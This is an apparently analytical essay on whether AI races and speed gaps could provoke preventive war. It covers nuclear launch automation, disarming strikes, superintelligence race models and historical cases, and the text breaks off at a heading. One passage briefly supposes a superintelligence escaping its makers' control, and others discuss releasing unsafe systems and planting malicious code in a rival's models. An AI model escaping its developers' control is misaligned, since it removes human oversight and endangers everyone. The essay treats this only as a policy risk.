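A brief search found no model of a war between two AI-enabled forces with different tempos. The nearest result comes from *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024), a general analysis, not specific to AI, of two players who make plans and try to read each other's. Each player wins half the time if a battle happens only when both are ready, but a player who can force the battle at any moment wins two-thirds of the time. Having this initiative instead of facing a rival who has it would therefore raise a player's chance of winning by 33 percentage points, which is above the 25-point threshold for war when fighting destroys a fifth of the value at stake. However, the rules of the game give one player the initiative regardless of how fast either side finds and hits targets.

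### What a slower state can do instead of attacking

A laggard can reduce L, the penalty for waiting, without starting a war, but some ways of doing this are much more likely than others to start one by accident.

| Response | What it guards against | Effect on the risk of war by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Losing weapons before they can fire | Large increase, because a false alarm can trigger a launch |
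| Giving launch authority to local commanders | Losing leaders or communications | Increase, because more people can start a war |
| Automating launch decisions | Losing leaders, or reacting too slowly | Large increase, because nobody may catch an error |
| Dispersing mobile launchers | Being caught at base | Some increase, from faster driving and less communication |
| Netting, decoys and deep bunkers | Being found or destroyed | Little |
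| Reserves, spare command posts and plans for a long war | Failing to recover | Little |

A state with a launch-on-warning policy fires when its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was malfunctioning. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position would trust the machine, or that a state confident in its software would have no one in that role. The software would also have been trained on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones.

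A government might still prefer a small, continuing risk of accidental war to the certain harm of attacking now. If launch on warning added 0.5% a year to the chance of an accidental war, the risk over 20 years would be about 10%. That risk is terrible for the world, but a frightened government could prefer it to either starting a war deliberately or losing its arsenal.

Delegating launch authority can even reduce the pressure to launch in a hurry. The Soviet Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, had sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. Former Soviet officers have said it was meant to reassure their own leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning because retaliation no longer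 depended on their survival. Britain has a simpler arrangement, in which submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country.

States might also automate to make their threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, then showed them different Russian threats. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. Some evidence, which varied between the studies, suggested that automated threats were more credible or effective than threats that left the decision to people. Members of the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the politicians did not. If national leaders share the politicians' view, they may underestimate the danger of automating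 nuclear threats.

Dispersal and hiding are safer but still carry risks. In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed options such as covering roads with netting, building decoy launchers and moving real ones under cloud cover, all of which require only fairly simple technology. Driving launchers faster makes them harder to hit but more likely to crash. Sending fewer signals makes them harder to locate but makes mistakes harder for commanders to correct.

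Planning for a long war can ease a state's fear that it won't recover from a first strike. If A keeps missiles, spare parts and trained staff away from the places B would hit first, A might lose a battle to B's eight strikes in 48 hours without losing the war. These preparations don't require anyone to decide faster. They suit a large country with reserves better than a small one whose capital is an hour's drive from the border, and they don't help if a rival can take what it wants in three days and then defend it.

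### Why confident states may take fewer risks with AI

Horowitz tries to predict when states will choose the dangerous responses. He starts from the gap between how well people think a technology works and how well it actually works, and he expects this gap to change as the technology matures.

In the first period, people trust the technology too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and they followed its bad advice even when other, fully reliable information contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced trust in the American Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly-fire incidents.

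After some failures, people may trust the technology too little, even though it has improved. Horowitz calls this a trust gap. For example, Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available. With enough experience, people's beliefs about the technology come to match its performance, a stage Horowitz calls calibration.

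Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous. A military might rely on unready software to detect an attack, or take chances in a crisis because it believes AI has located the enemy's forces. During a trust gap, leaders might instead ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. A little distrust may be useful because it keeps officers checking for errors. Horowitz does not claim that every technology follows this path, and he thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability.

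The theory is better at explaining how a state handles its own systems than how it judges a rival's. A military learns from exercises and accidents that its own software is worse, or better, than it thought, but it cannot learn this about a rival's secret system. State A could therefore judge its own AI realistically and still greatly overestimate State B's.

Horowitz's main prediction is that nuclear-armed states will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. A state that expects it could retaliate has little reason to accept an unreliable system for speed. The United States decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 nuclear bomber and declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use. Russia, by contrast, has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed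 bombers. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might also find automation tempting.

These examples fit the prediction, but they don't test it very well. Russia has weaker conventional forces than the United States, so it might rely on risky nuclear systems even if it were sure that its arsenal would survive. Horowitz also argues that autocrats may automate because they fear their own soldiers would disobey, a motive that has nothing to do with a rival's speed.

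If Horowitz is right, the lagging states with the least secure arsenals will be the most willing to automate and the least willing to accept limits. He proposes agreements to keep people in control of nuclear launches and to share information about incidents with autonomous systems, but he expects states that fear a sudden attack on their leadership to resist agreements on human control. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Putting that into practice is harder because nuclear powers have not agreed on what human control means or how to hold each other to it, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes.

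### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Whether states should be confident depends partly on what AI can do to a nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways to stop a rival from retaliating: destroy all its weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences to stop any surviving missiles. They expect AI to help with each but doubt it will be enough.

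Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI could combine readings from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for faint wakes. But seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and a defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. A single boat that escapes detection may carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers are easier to find because AI can search satellite images and sharply reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb. Hacking is the biggest uncertainty for command networks. A hacker who broke in could delay a response, but the owner might detect the intrusion and take it for the start of an attack.

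Fearon argues more generally, in a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, that AI will not end nuclear vulnerability. A disarming strike would be a single operation with thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it against the real target. AI might improve simulations, but the attacker would have no good way to tell whether the simulations were right.

If an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, and the chances are independent, it will destroy all 100 only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per weapon it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent. One convincing type of decoy or one broken communication link could save dozens of weapons at once, and the attacker might discover the problem only after it had started a nuclear war.

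Fearon also points to randomisation. If a general picks a direction of attack by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will reveal the choice before the order goes out. Launcher crews could choose hiding places the same way. A state that lost faith in its missiles could deliver nuclear weapons by other means, such as undersea drones or devices smuggled into the rival's territory. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields. Such methods could restore deterrence but, as Fearon recognises, could also make accidents and loss of control more likely.

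Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. According to Fearon, Geist argues that results in theoretical computer science show that no AI could solve the sensor-fusion problem that a fully successful first strike would pose. Sensor fusion means combining partial readings from many instruments into one picture, which requires working out which readings belong to the same object. If three sensors each pick up ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match their readings. If the defender adds ten decoys, the number rises to about 6 × 10³⁶.

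A good algorithm doesn't need to check every combination, and a problem that is intractable in general may still have approximate answers that are right most of the time. Such answers might be enough to win a conventional battle, but a nuclear attacker needs to be right about almost every weapon. Winter-Levy agrees with Geist that the technical problems are very hard, but he is not sure he would go as far as Geist does.

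Some strategists think it is worth being able to destroy most of a rival's arsenal, even if some weapons survive, because losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This damage-limitation view has long influenced American policy. But an attacker that destroyed 295 of 300 weapons would still face five. Fearon responds that nuclear crises are more like auctions than contests of strength, with each side bidding by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but still cannot safely invade it.

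Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that disarming strikes have been physically possible but unaffordable. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. But if AI did most of the design and engineering and brought the interceptor down to $100,000, the state leading in AI could buy defences faster than its rival could buy missiles. It could also afford fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

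Pimpale's own figures show that a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. Research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending at two American rocket companies, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI did all of that work for free. A tenfold saving would require deep cuts in production and component costs too, which Pimpale expects because much of that work is also engineering and paperwork. A rival would also see thousands of satellites and interceptors going into orbit and have years to respond, although Pimpale replies that a state already behind could go broke trying to keep up.

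Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI creates new threats faster than states can adapt to them. If it does, the result can be a temporary window of vulnerability. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the U.S. Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. That advantage never came close to making a disarming strike possible. A future window could be harder to notice, because a state could get much better at analysing data it already collects without building anything its rivals could see.

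The argument for striking first is strongest against conventional forces, which are easier to disarm. Even there, Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. He adds that both sides may be less willing to start a complicated operation if each suspects the other has secretly hacked its systems. The first state to find and remove such intrusions while disabling its rival's networks would have a real but temporary advantage.

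### When leaders fear a capability that may not exist

Leaders may not accept Fearon's reasoning, or may never hear it, and Mueller's point that beliefs matter more than actual progress also applies here. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that a state which thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". This could happen even if the rival has no real prospect of disarming it.

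The Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, built a computer program to compare Soviet and American power and warn when a preemptive nuclear strike would be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. During a NATO exercise in 1983, Moscow reportedly put some forces on higher alert, but it did not attack.

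Doubt about whether a disarming strike would work affects the two sides differently. Suppose everyone agrees that B has a 60% chance of destroying A's nuclear weapons. B would be mad to try, since there is a 40% chance of retaliation against its cities. But A can hardly feel safe with an arsenal that would probably not survive an attack. A technology can therefore frighten the other side even when it is far too unreliable to use. Lalwani asks whether an American president would act on an AI system's assessment that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon, and China's leaders cannot be sure of the answer either.

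Attacking B would not make A's weapons any safer if B could still retaliate, so A has better reason to respond to its fear by hiding its launchers, building more of them or adopting launch on warning. Pimpale expects states to begin such changes well before the leader has finished building anything. He also lists sabotage of the leader's AI programme as an option for the laggard, but notes that it would work only if done early.

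Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if leaders come to believe their chances have improved. He is more worried about fear on both sides during a crisis. If state A puts its missiles on alert because it fears being disarmed, state B may take this as a sign that A is about to fire. B then has a reason to move sooner, and A knows this.

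## Arguments that a race to transformative AI would lead to early attack

A state might also attack because of the AI a rival is developing, years before the rival's armed forces get any faster. Most writing on AI and preventive war concerns this fear about the pace of AI development, rather than the speed of military operations. The argument for an early attack has five steps.

1. The leader's advantage in AI grows instead of shrinking.
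2. The growing lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The laggard sees this coming while there is still time to act.
4. The laggard has a way to stop it.
5. The laggard can bear the cost of trying.

Americans who want to race to superintelligence assume that it would bring military dominance and that governments understand the stakes. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if both assumptions hold, China and Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. They don't try to prove that superintelligence would bring dominance. They see three reasons the rivals might not attack. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the assumption that governments understand the stakes. The project might stay secret, but this is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might think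 they could win the race, but then the race is close and the United States could lose it.

### How a lead grows

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

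Suppose the leader's best model has a horizon of 27 hours and the laggard is six months behind. If horizons double every 3.6 months, six months is 1.67 doublings, or a factor of about 3.2, so the laggard's best model can handle tasks of about eight and a half hours. What happens next depends on how fast the laggard progresses.

| Laggard's doubling time | Leader's horizon as a multiple of the laggard's, today | After one year | After two years | Laggard's delay after two years |
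|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1 month |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6 months |
| 5 months | 3.2 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 13 months |

In the last row the ratio nearly doubles every year. In the middle row the ratio stays constant, although the gap in hours grows from about 18 to 186 within a year. A general staff in that position would see itself falling further behind if it plotted the gap in hours, but would see a steady lag if it plotted the gap in months.

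People usually expect a lead in AI to grow because AI now helps to build better AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung suggest that this feedback may already have begun, since coding agents do so much of the engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

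The laggard would get the same help from its own models, only later. But if progress speeds up, the laggard's models fall further behind even if it follows the leader's path at a fixed delay. Once the leader's horizon doubles every 1.8 months, a six-month delay is 3.3 doublings, so the leader's horizon is about 10 times the laggard's instead of 3.2 times.

None of this measures military power. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that succeeds on half of them may be too unreliable for a missile battery. A longer time horizon also doesn't show how many missiles a factory can make. In Powell's model, the incentive to strike depends on how far the laggard expects its probability of winning to fall, and nobody knows how to convert a ratio of task lengths into a change in that probability. A six-month lead matters in war only if the leader can turn it into something militarily useful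 before the laggard catches up. That is plausible for a hacking tool, which engineers can copy to every unit in a day, but much less plausible for a submarine fleet.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it caused a very sudden leap in what the state's forces could do. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up, or see where the state's AI project was heading and interfere with it.

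In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a better than even chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. It might do so by outgrowing the rest of the world economically, inventing new weapons or undermining its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Delaney argues that this makes the commitment problem especially severe, because states keep promises partly because others can punish them for cheating, and nobody could punish a state with a decisive advantage.

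A state with such an advantage might still choose not to use it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a leading state could be certain of beating China and still lose a lot by fighting. A confrontation would divert resources from a booming economy, and a few surviving warheads could reach American cities. But he also notes that the leading state might want to weaken China early to stop it from catching up and becoming a threat again.

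The leading state might also lose control of the system it builds. If an American superintelligence escaped its makers, China might be no better off than after an American victory. Evidence of the leader's good intentions would not reassure a laggard with this fear, because the laggard doubts the leader's competence.

The second step is weaker than the first. Fearon's reasons for thinking that nuclear deterrence would survive AI count against it, and Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. But the leaders of the state that is behind decide whether to attack, and they may weigh the evidence differently.

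### Seeing it in time

The first two steps require rapid progress, while the third requires progress slow enough for the laggard to notice and react. The laggard would have no time to attack if the leader jumped ahead in a week, and could probably keep up if the process took 20 years. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would satisfy both conditions. That may well be the most likely speed, but the argument fails if the transition is faster or slower.

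A state that is behind can use satellite images to see how large a rival's data centres are, but it would need spies or hackers to learn how good the rival's models are. Delaney doubts that American companies could keep Chinese intelligence out. Laboratories in both countries state their aims openly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that all the major American laboratories have named AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while China's top laboratories talk about helping their country to lead the world in AI by 2030.

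The lagging state might also mistake a private company's work for a government project. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The analysts consistently treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Rendall and colleagues are doubtful, in large part because they think politicians will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have seen it. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If these doubters are wrong, China could be taken by surprise. But disbelief can't be relied on to prevent an attack. Chinese officials can already read Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and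 a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Even leaders who take the technology seriously may not be sure enough to act. Patell and Guest list three things these leaders could doubt: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten their country's survival. If the leaders gave each a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones were true, they would put the chance of all three at about 34%.

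In the earlier example, a patient laggard's chance of winning a war may fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and fighting destroys a fifth of the prize. Attacking now is worth 0.32 of the prize per period. Waiting can get the laggard up to 0.28 per period if its chance of winning falls, or up to 0.52 if it doesn't. The laggard should therefore attack only if it is at least 83% sure that its chance will fall. A government with ordinary doubts about an unprecedented technology would be much less sure than that.

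### Stopping a rival, and the price of trying

Delaney ranks the laggard's options by severity:

- cyberattacks on data centres and training runs
- deniable sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut cables or damage power connections
- frequent assassinations of leading researchers
- conventional missile strikes
- tactical nuclear strikes on AI facilities
- nuclear explosions high above the country, which would wreck electronics over a wide area

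He expects a state to be far less willing to use the later options. The milder ones may not achieve much. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The researcher also doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, and notes that there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

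Delaney is less pessimistic about the laggard's chances, because AI computing power is still concentrated in a fairly small number of places and moving it underground would be slow and costly. He also describes a subtler approach, in which the laggard plants malicious code in the leader's models, or claims that it has. The leader might then be afraid to use its AI for military purposes.

A successful attack might still gain the laggard little time. Suppose the laggard's horizon doubles every five months and it halts the leader's progress for six months. The laggard's horizon doubles 1.2 times during the halt, so the ratio of the leader's horizon to the laggard's falls from 3.2 to 1.4. The leader then resumes at its old speed and restores the original ratio in about 15 months. If the laggard could match the leader's pace, the same halt would permanently erase almost the whole lead. So the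 laggard that is losing ground fastest has the strongest motive to attack but gains the least from each attack. It would have to attack repeatedly, and the leader would expect further attacks after the first.

A full nuclear exchange would be at least as bad for the lagging state as the future it was trying to avoid, so Katzke and Futerman expect any attack to be limited. The lagging state might believe that it could use cyber or conventional weapons, or even a few tactical nuclear ones, without starting a general war. They suggest that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely, because attacking would seem safer.

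Whether an attack seems worthwhile depends heavily on how likely the laggard thinks it is to escalate. Suppose a limited attack destroys 5% of the value at stake if it stays limited, and 90% if it grows into a nuclear war. With a 5% chance of escalation, the expected loss is about 9%, and on Powell's formula a fall of about ten percentage points in the laggard's odds would justify the attack. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is 22% and the necessary fall is 28 points. These figures favour attacking, since the formula assumes that the attack is decisive. China may find it particularly hard to keep a missile attack from escalating. Delaney notes that its longest-range missiles don't seem to allow a strike that Americans could recognise as non-nuclear while it was in flight.

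Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and a data centre doing AI research looks much like one serving videos. But they think either country might take the risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an explosive rate.

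An attack might also come during a war that began over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Once American and Chinese forces were already fighting, Delaney says, strikes on AI facilities would seem less outlandish. This seems to me more believable than a surprise attack in peacetime, because the state that is behind would already have suffered much of the harm of war.

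### How likely is the whole chain?

Delaney assesses Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a theory that rivals will deter each other from racing by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. He estimates a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance that all three happen.

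The first two figures matter most for the question of early attack, and together they imply a 42% chance of one. That is high, but it covers everything on Delaney's list, and he thinks cyberattacks are much more likely than missile attacks, so it is not the chance of war.

Multiplying also assumes that the steps are largely independent, which they may not be. Suppose each of the argument's five steps has a 70% chance of holding. If they are independent, the whole chain holds 17% of the time. Now suppose instead that two futures are equally likely. In one, AI improves explosively and visibly, and each step has a 95% chance. In the other, progress is slow and hard to observe, and each step has a 45% chance. The average for each step is still 70%, but the whole chain now holds about 40% of the time, and almost all of that risk comes from the explosive future. A single forecast can therefore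 average over two very different worlds, one in which early attack is very unlikely and one in which it is a serious possibility.

### A leader with a monopoly

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND have studied the question most directly. They began with the political science of preventive war and asked what would follow if technologists were right about AGI. They released a first version in May 2025. RAND later published a revision, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which broadened the question from preventive war to preventive military action.

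Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes their four main variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, including its size and speed
- how well the available preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

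The first three correspond roughly to the steps above. The fourth is easy to forget. A laggard has reason to strike early only if it believes both that the leader will become much stronger and that the leader will use its strength against it. Canada, for example, will probably fall far behind the United States in AI, but it has no plans to attack.

According to Burdette and Demelash, the danger of an early attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark concludes from this that experts who persuade politicians that AI will be immensely powerful may also be making an attack more likely.

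Burdette and Demelash then work through three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war. They find that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version reaches the same conclusions.

The earlier models help to explain the second finding, which conflicts with the usual picture of a desperate laggard. Before anyone has AGI, the laggard has to act on a forecast of the technology that may be wrong. It is also already the weaker side, and its rival can retaliate at full strength. A state that has just built AGI knows that the technology works. Its odds in a war may never be better, it expects them to fall once rivals catch up, and it may think that AI has reduced the losses from fighting. Suppose its chance of winning is 90% now and will be 50% once its rival also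 has AGI, and a war would destroy a tenth of the value at stake. Its chance of winning will then fall by 40 points, while under Powell's formula a fall of 11 points is enough to give it a reason to attack.

A commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes the same temptation. A country with the only AGI could use the equivalent of 100 million brilliant codebreakers against its enemies' networks and send out millions of expertly piloted drones, and it might attack before its rivals could do the same. Leaders can also consider force before their country has a monopoly on AGI. In September 2026, a former Obama administration official called on the United States to consider strikes on Chinese data centres to keep China from reaching AGI (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*).

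However, a laggard that expects the leader to attack after building AGI has another reason to act early, because waiting would only delay the war and leave it fighting on worse terms. Bas and Coe found this effect in their model of two states competing for a new weapon. The leader's temptation to attack and the laggard's fear may therefore be linked. The low overall probability also rests on judgment about scenarios that have never happened, so it is better evidence about which situations to worry about than about how much to worry.

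### What a laggard gains by waiting

A laggard might copy the leader instead of attacking. Delaney thinks China may be confident that it can copy the leader's advances quickly, particularly if it can steal the leader's models well into a period of rapid improvement. An attack would put this copying at risk, since the leader would tighten its security and might stop selling or publishing anything useful. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence.

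The laggard may also expect the lead to be temporary. Patell and Guest point out that the laggard could count on catching up in AI or gaining a strategic advantage unrelated to AI. It would then need to get through a few dangerous years, which is much easier than living forever under a dominant enemy.

Jackson, writing for RAND in July 2026, gives a reason to think that the first country to build advanced AI may not stay ahead. He compares the race to build it to a sprint, and the years of using it to a marathon in which the runners carry buckets of stones. He expects AI accidents to become normal as companies and governments add unpredictable systems to already complicated networks. Each country will keep benefiting from AI and keep suffering accidents, misuse and disruption, and its long-run position will depend on the balance between them.

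Suppose the leader gains 10 units a year from advanced AI but loses 4 to accidents, for a net gain of 6. The laggard gets the technology two years later and gains 9 a year, but it manages the risks better and loses 1, for a net gain of 8. After four years the leader is ahead by 24 to 16. After eight they are level at 48, and from then on the laggard leads. A laggard that expected this would be foolish to start a war in the first year.

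Jackson's argument works best for the middle range of futures he describes, in which AI is neither a miracle nor a catastrophe. It also requires the state that is behind to survive long enough for endurance to matter. Better accident prevention would not help that state if the leader could disarm everyone else in its first two years. Some accidents would also cross borders, so a careless country's mistakes might still harm a careful one.

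The leader can remove some of these reasons to wait. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such data centres overseas to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

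Suppose each new Chinese model, on the day it comes out, matches the American frontier of six months earlier. With a release every six months, the newest Chinese model is nine months behind midway between releases, which is a ratio of 5.7 at METR's doubling time. With a release every 12 months, it is a year behind at the midpoint, and the ratio is about 10. This assumes that having less computing power wouldn't make each release worse, though it probably would.

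The export rule makes it harder for a laggard to follow the leader quickly, even with stolen models, because it also needs chips to run them. This strengthens the first step of the argument for early attack. It doesn't mean China will attack, since the rule affects commercial laboratories more directly than the armed forces, and Washington could relax it, which gives China something to negotiate for. But an export control designed to protect a lead can also convince the other side that its position will only get worse, and a more effective control will strengthen that impression.

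### Ambiguity and speed

Sarah Kreps disputes the idea that slower progress would be safer because rapid change makes early attack tempting. In "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when no government can tell how far its rivals have got. Any rumour of a breakthrough during that period could lead a government to misjudge the balance of power, so faster development could make the world more stable by ending the uncertainty sooner.

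Suppose each year of ambiguity carries a 2% chance that some government attacks by mistake. The total risk would be 18% over ten years and 6% over three. Speeding up to shorten the period from ten years to three would be worthwhile if it added less than 12 percentage points of risk in other ways. Burdette and Demelash expect rapid change to increase the pressure to attack, which casts doubt on whether the added risk would stay below that level.

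RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarises a study that draws on past power shifts and nuclear programmes. According to the summary, uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Bas and Coe's models also suggest restraint, because a state that can't tell when its rival will succeed has no obvious moment to strike.

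Kreps is most persuasive about false alarms, which clear evidence would expose. She is less persuasive about cases where the leader really is about to gain a decisive advantage, because a laggard with clear evidence of this would conclude that it has to act now. Her case also depends on everyone being able to recognise AGI when it arrives. If progress is fast but hidden, governments would face the sudden shift without clear evidence of it.

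### Releasing an unsafe system first

A state that is behind and can't stop its rival might try to beat it by cutting corners on safety. In a December 2025 model of this behavior, Tan found that the prospect of a larger shared disaster does not slow a race already under way.

The model builds on the economics of investment under uncertainty. A firm that can build a factory now or later often benefits from waiting, because it may learn something that prevents an expensive mistake. Competition reduces the value of waiting, since a rival may take the market first. But in the usual models, a failed investment hurts only the firm that made it. When a failure ruins everyone, waiting offers no protection from a rival's mistake, and safety testing becomes what some in the industry call an "alignment tax", a delay that neither side thinks it can risk. Tan concludes that smaller disasters along the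 way would not serve as useful warnings, because they would not reduce the reward for coming first.

This result depends on each player expecting the rival to release anyway. Suppose the prize is worth 10, the expected harm to each side is 50, and each gets 0 if both wait. A player who thinks the rival will release with probability r expects −50r from waiting and −40 from releasing, so releasing is better only if r is above 80%. If the harm is 5,000, r must be above 99.8%. A larger disaster therefore encourages restraint when a player is unsure whether the rival will release. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

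Tan proposes two ways to remove the incentive to release too early. One is to make whoever releases the system liable for twice the harm to a single player, which is the total harm in a two-player game. The other is to share the winnings, so that coming second is less disastrous. Liability might influence a company, but it is hard to see who could enforce it against a superpower, and sharing the winnings faces the commitment problem again.

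If the laggard can sabotage the release, the shared harm affects its choice between waiting and sabotage, because successful sabotage prevents the disaster. In the example, a laggard facing a loss of 50 from the leader's release should be willing to accept a loss of up to 50 to stop it, or up to 5,000 if that is the expected harm. A government that believed its rival was about to release something catastrophic would then have a reason to attack even if it didn't fear being conquered and had no hope of winning the race itself.

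## Historical cases in which speed or staying power was running out

Nobody knows how a government would react to a rival on the verge of superintelligence, but governments have faced rivals that were about to become faster or could outlast them. In 1914, 1941 and 1967, leaders who thought time was against them went to war. American leaders had similar worries about the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War but attacked neither. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow raised the general question in *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984).

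In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera followed a few governments closely as their positions changed. He chose well-documented cases in which leaders saw a large advantage in attacking first or expected a large shift in power. If their plans became more aggressive when the advantage appeared and milder when it faded, the advantage was probably influencing their plans.

This method can show how leaders reasoned, but not how often such reasoning ends in war. Suppose leaders saw 100 windows in a century and attacked in five cases. A historian who studied only those five wars would find fear of decline in every one and miss the 95 windows that passed peacefully. Van Evera acknowledges that measuring the frequency would require data on power shifts worldwide and throughout history, which he did not collect. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, adds that good historians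 are wary of general lessons, which frustrates policymakers who want them.

Leaders' statements about a closing window also need careful reading, because a leader may believe the claim or may make it only to persuade others. In August 1939 Hitler told his generals that conditions for war would be worse in two or three years. Van Evera thinks Hitler relied on this argument to win over sceptical officers, who might otherwise have plotted to prevent the war, as they had in 1938.

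### Germany in 1914

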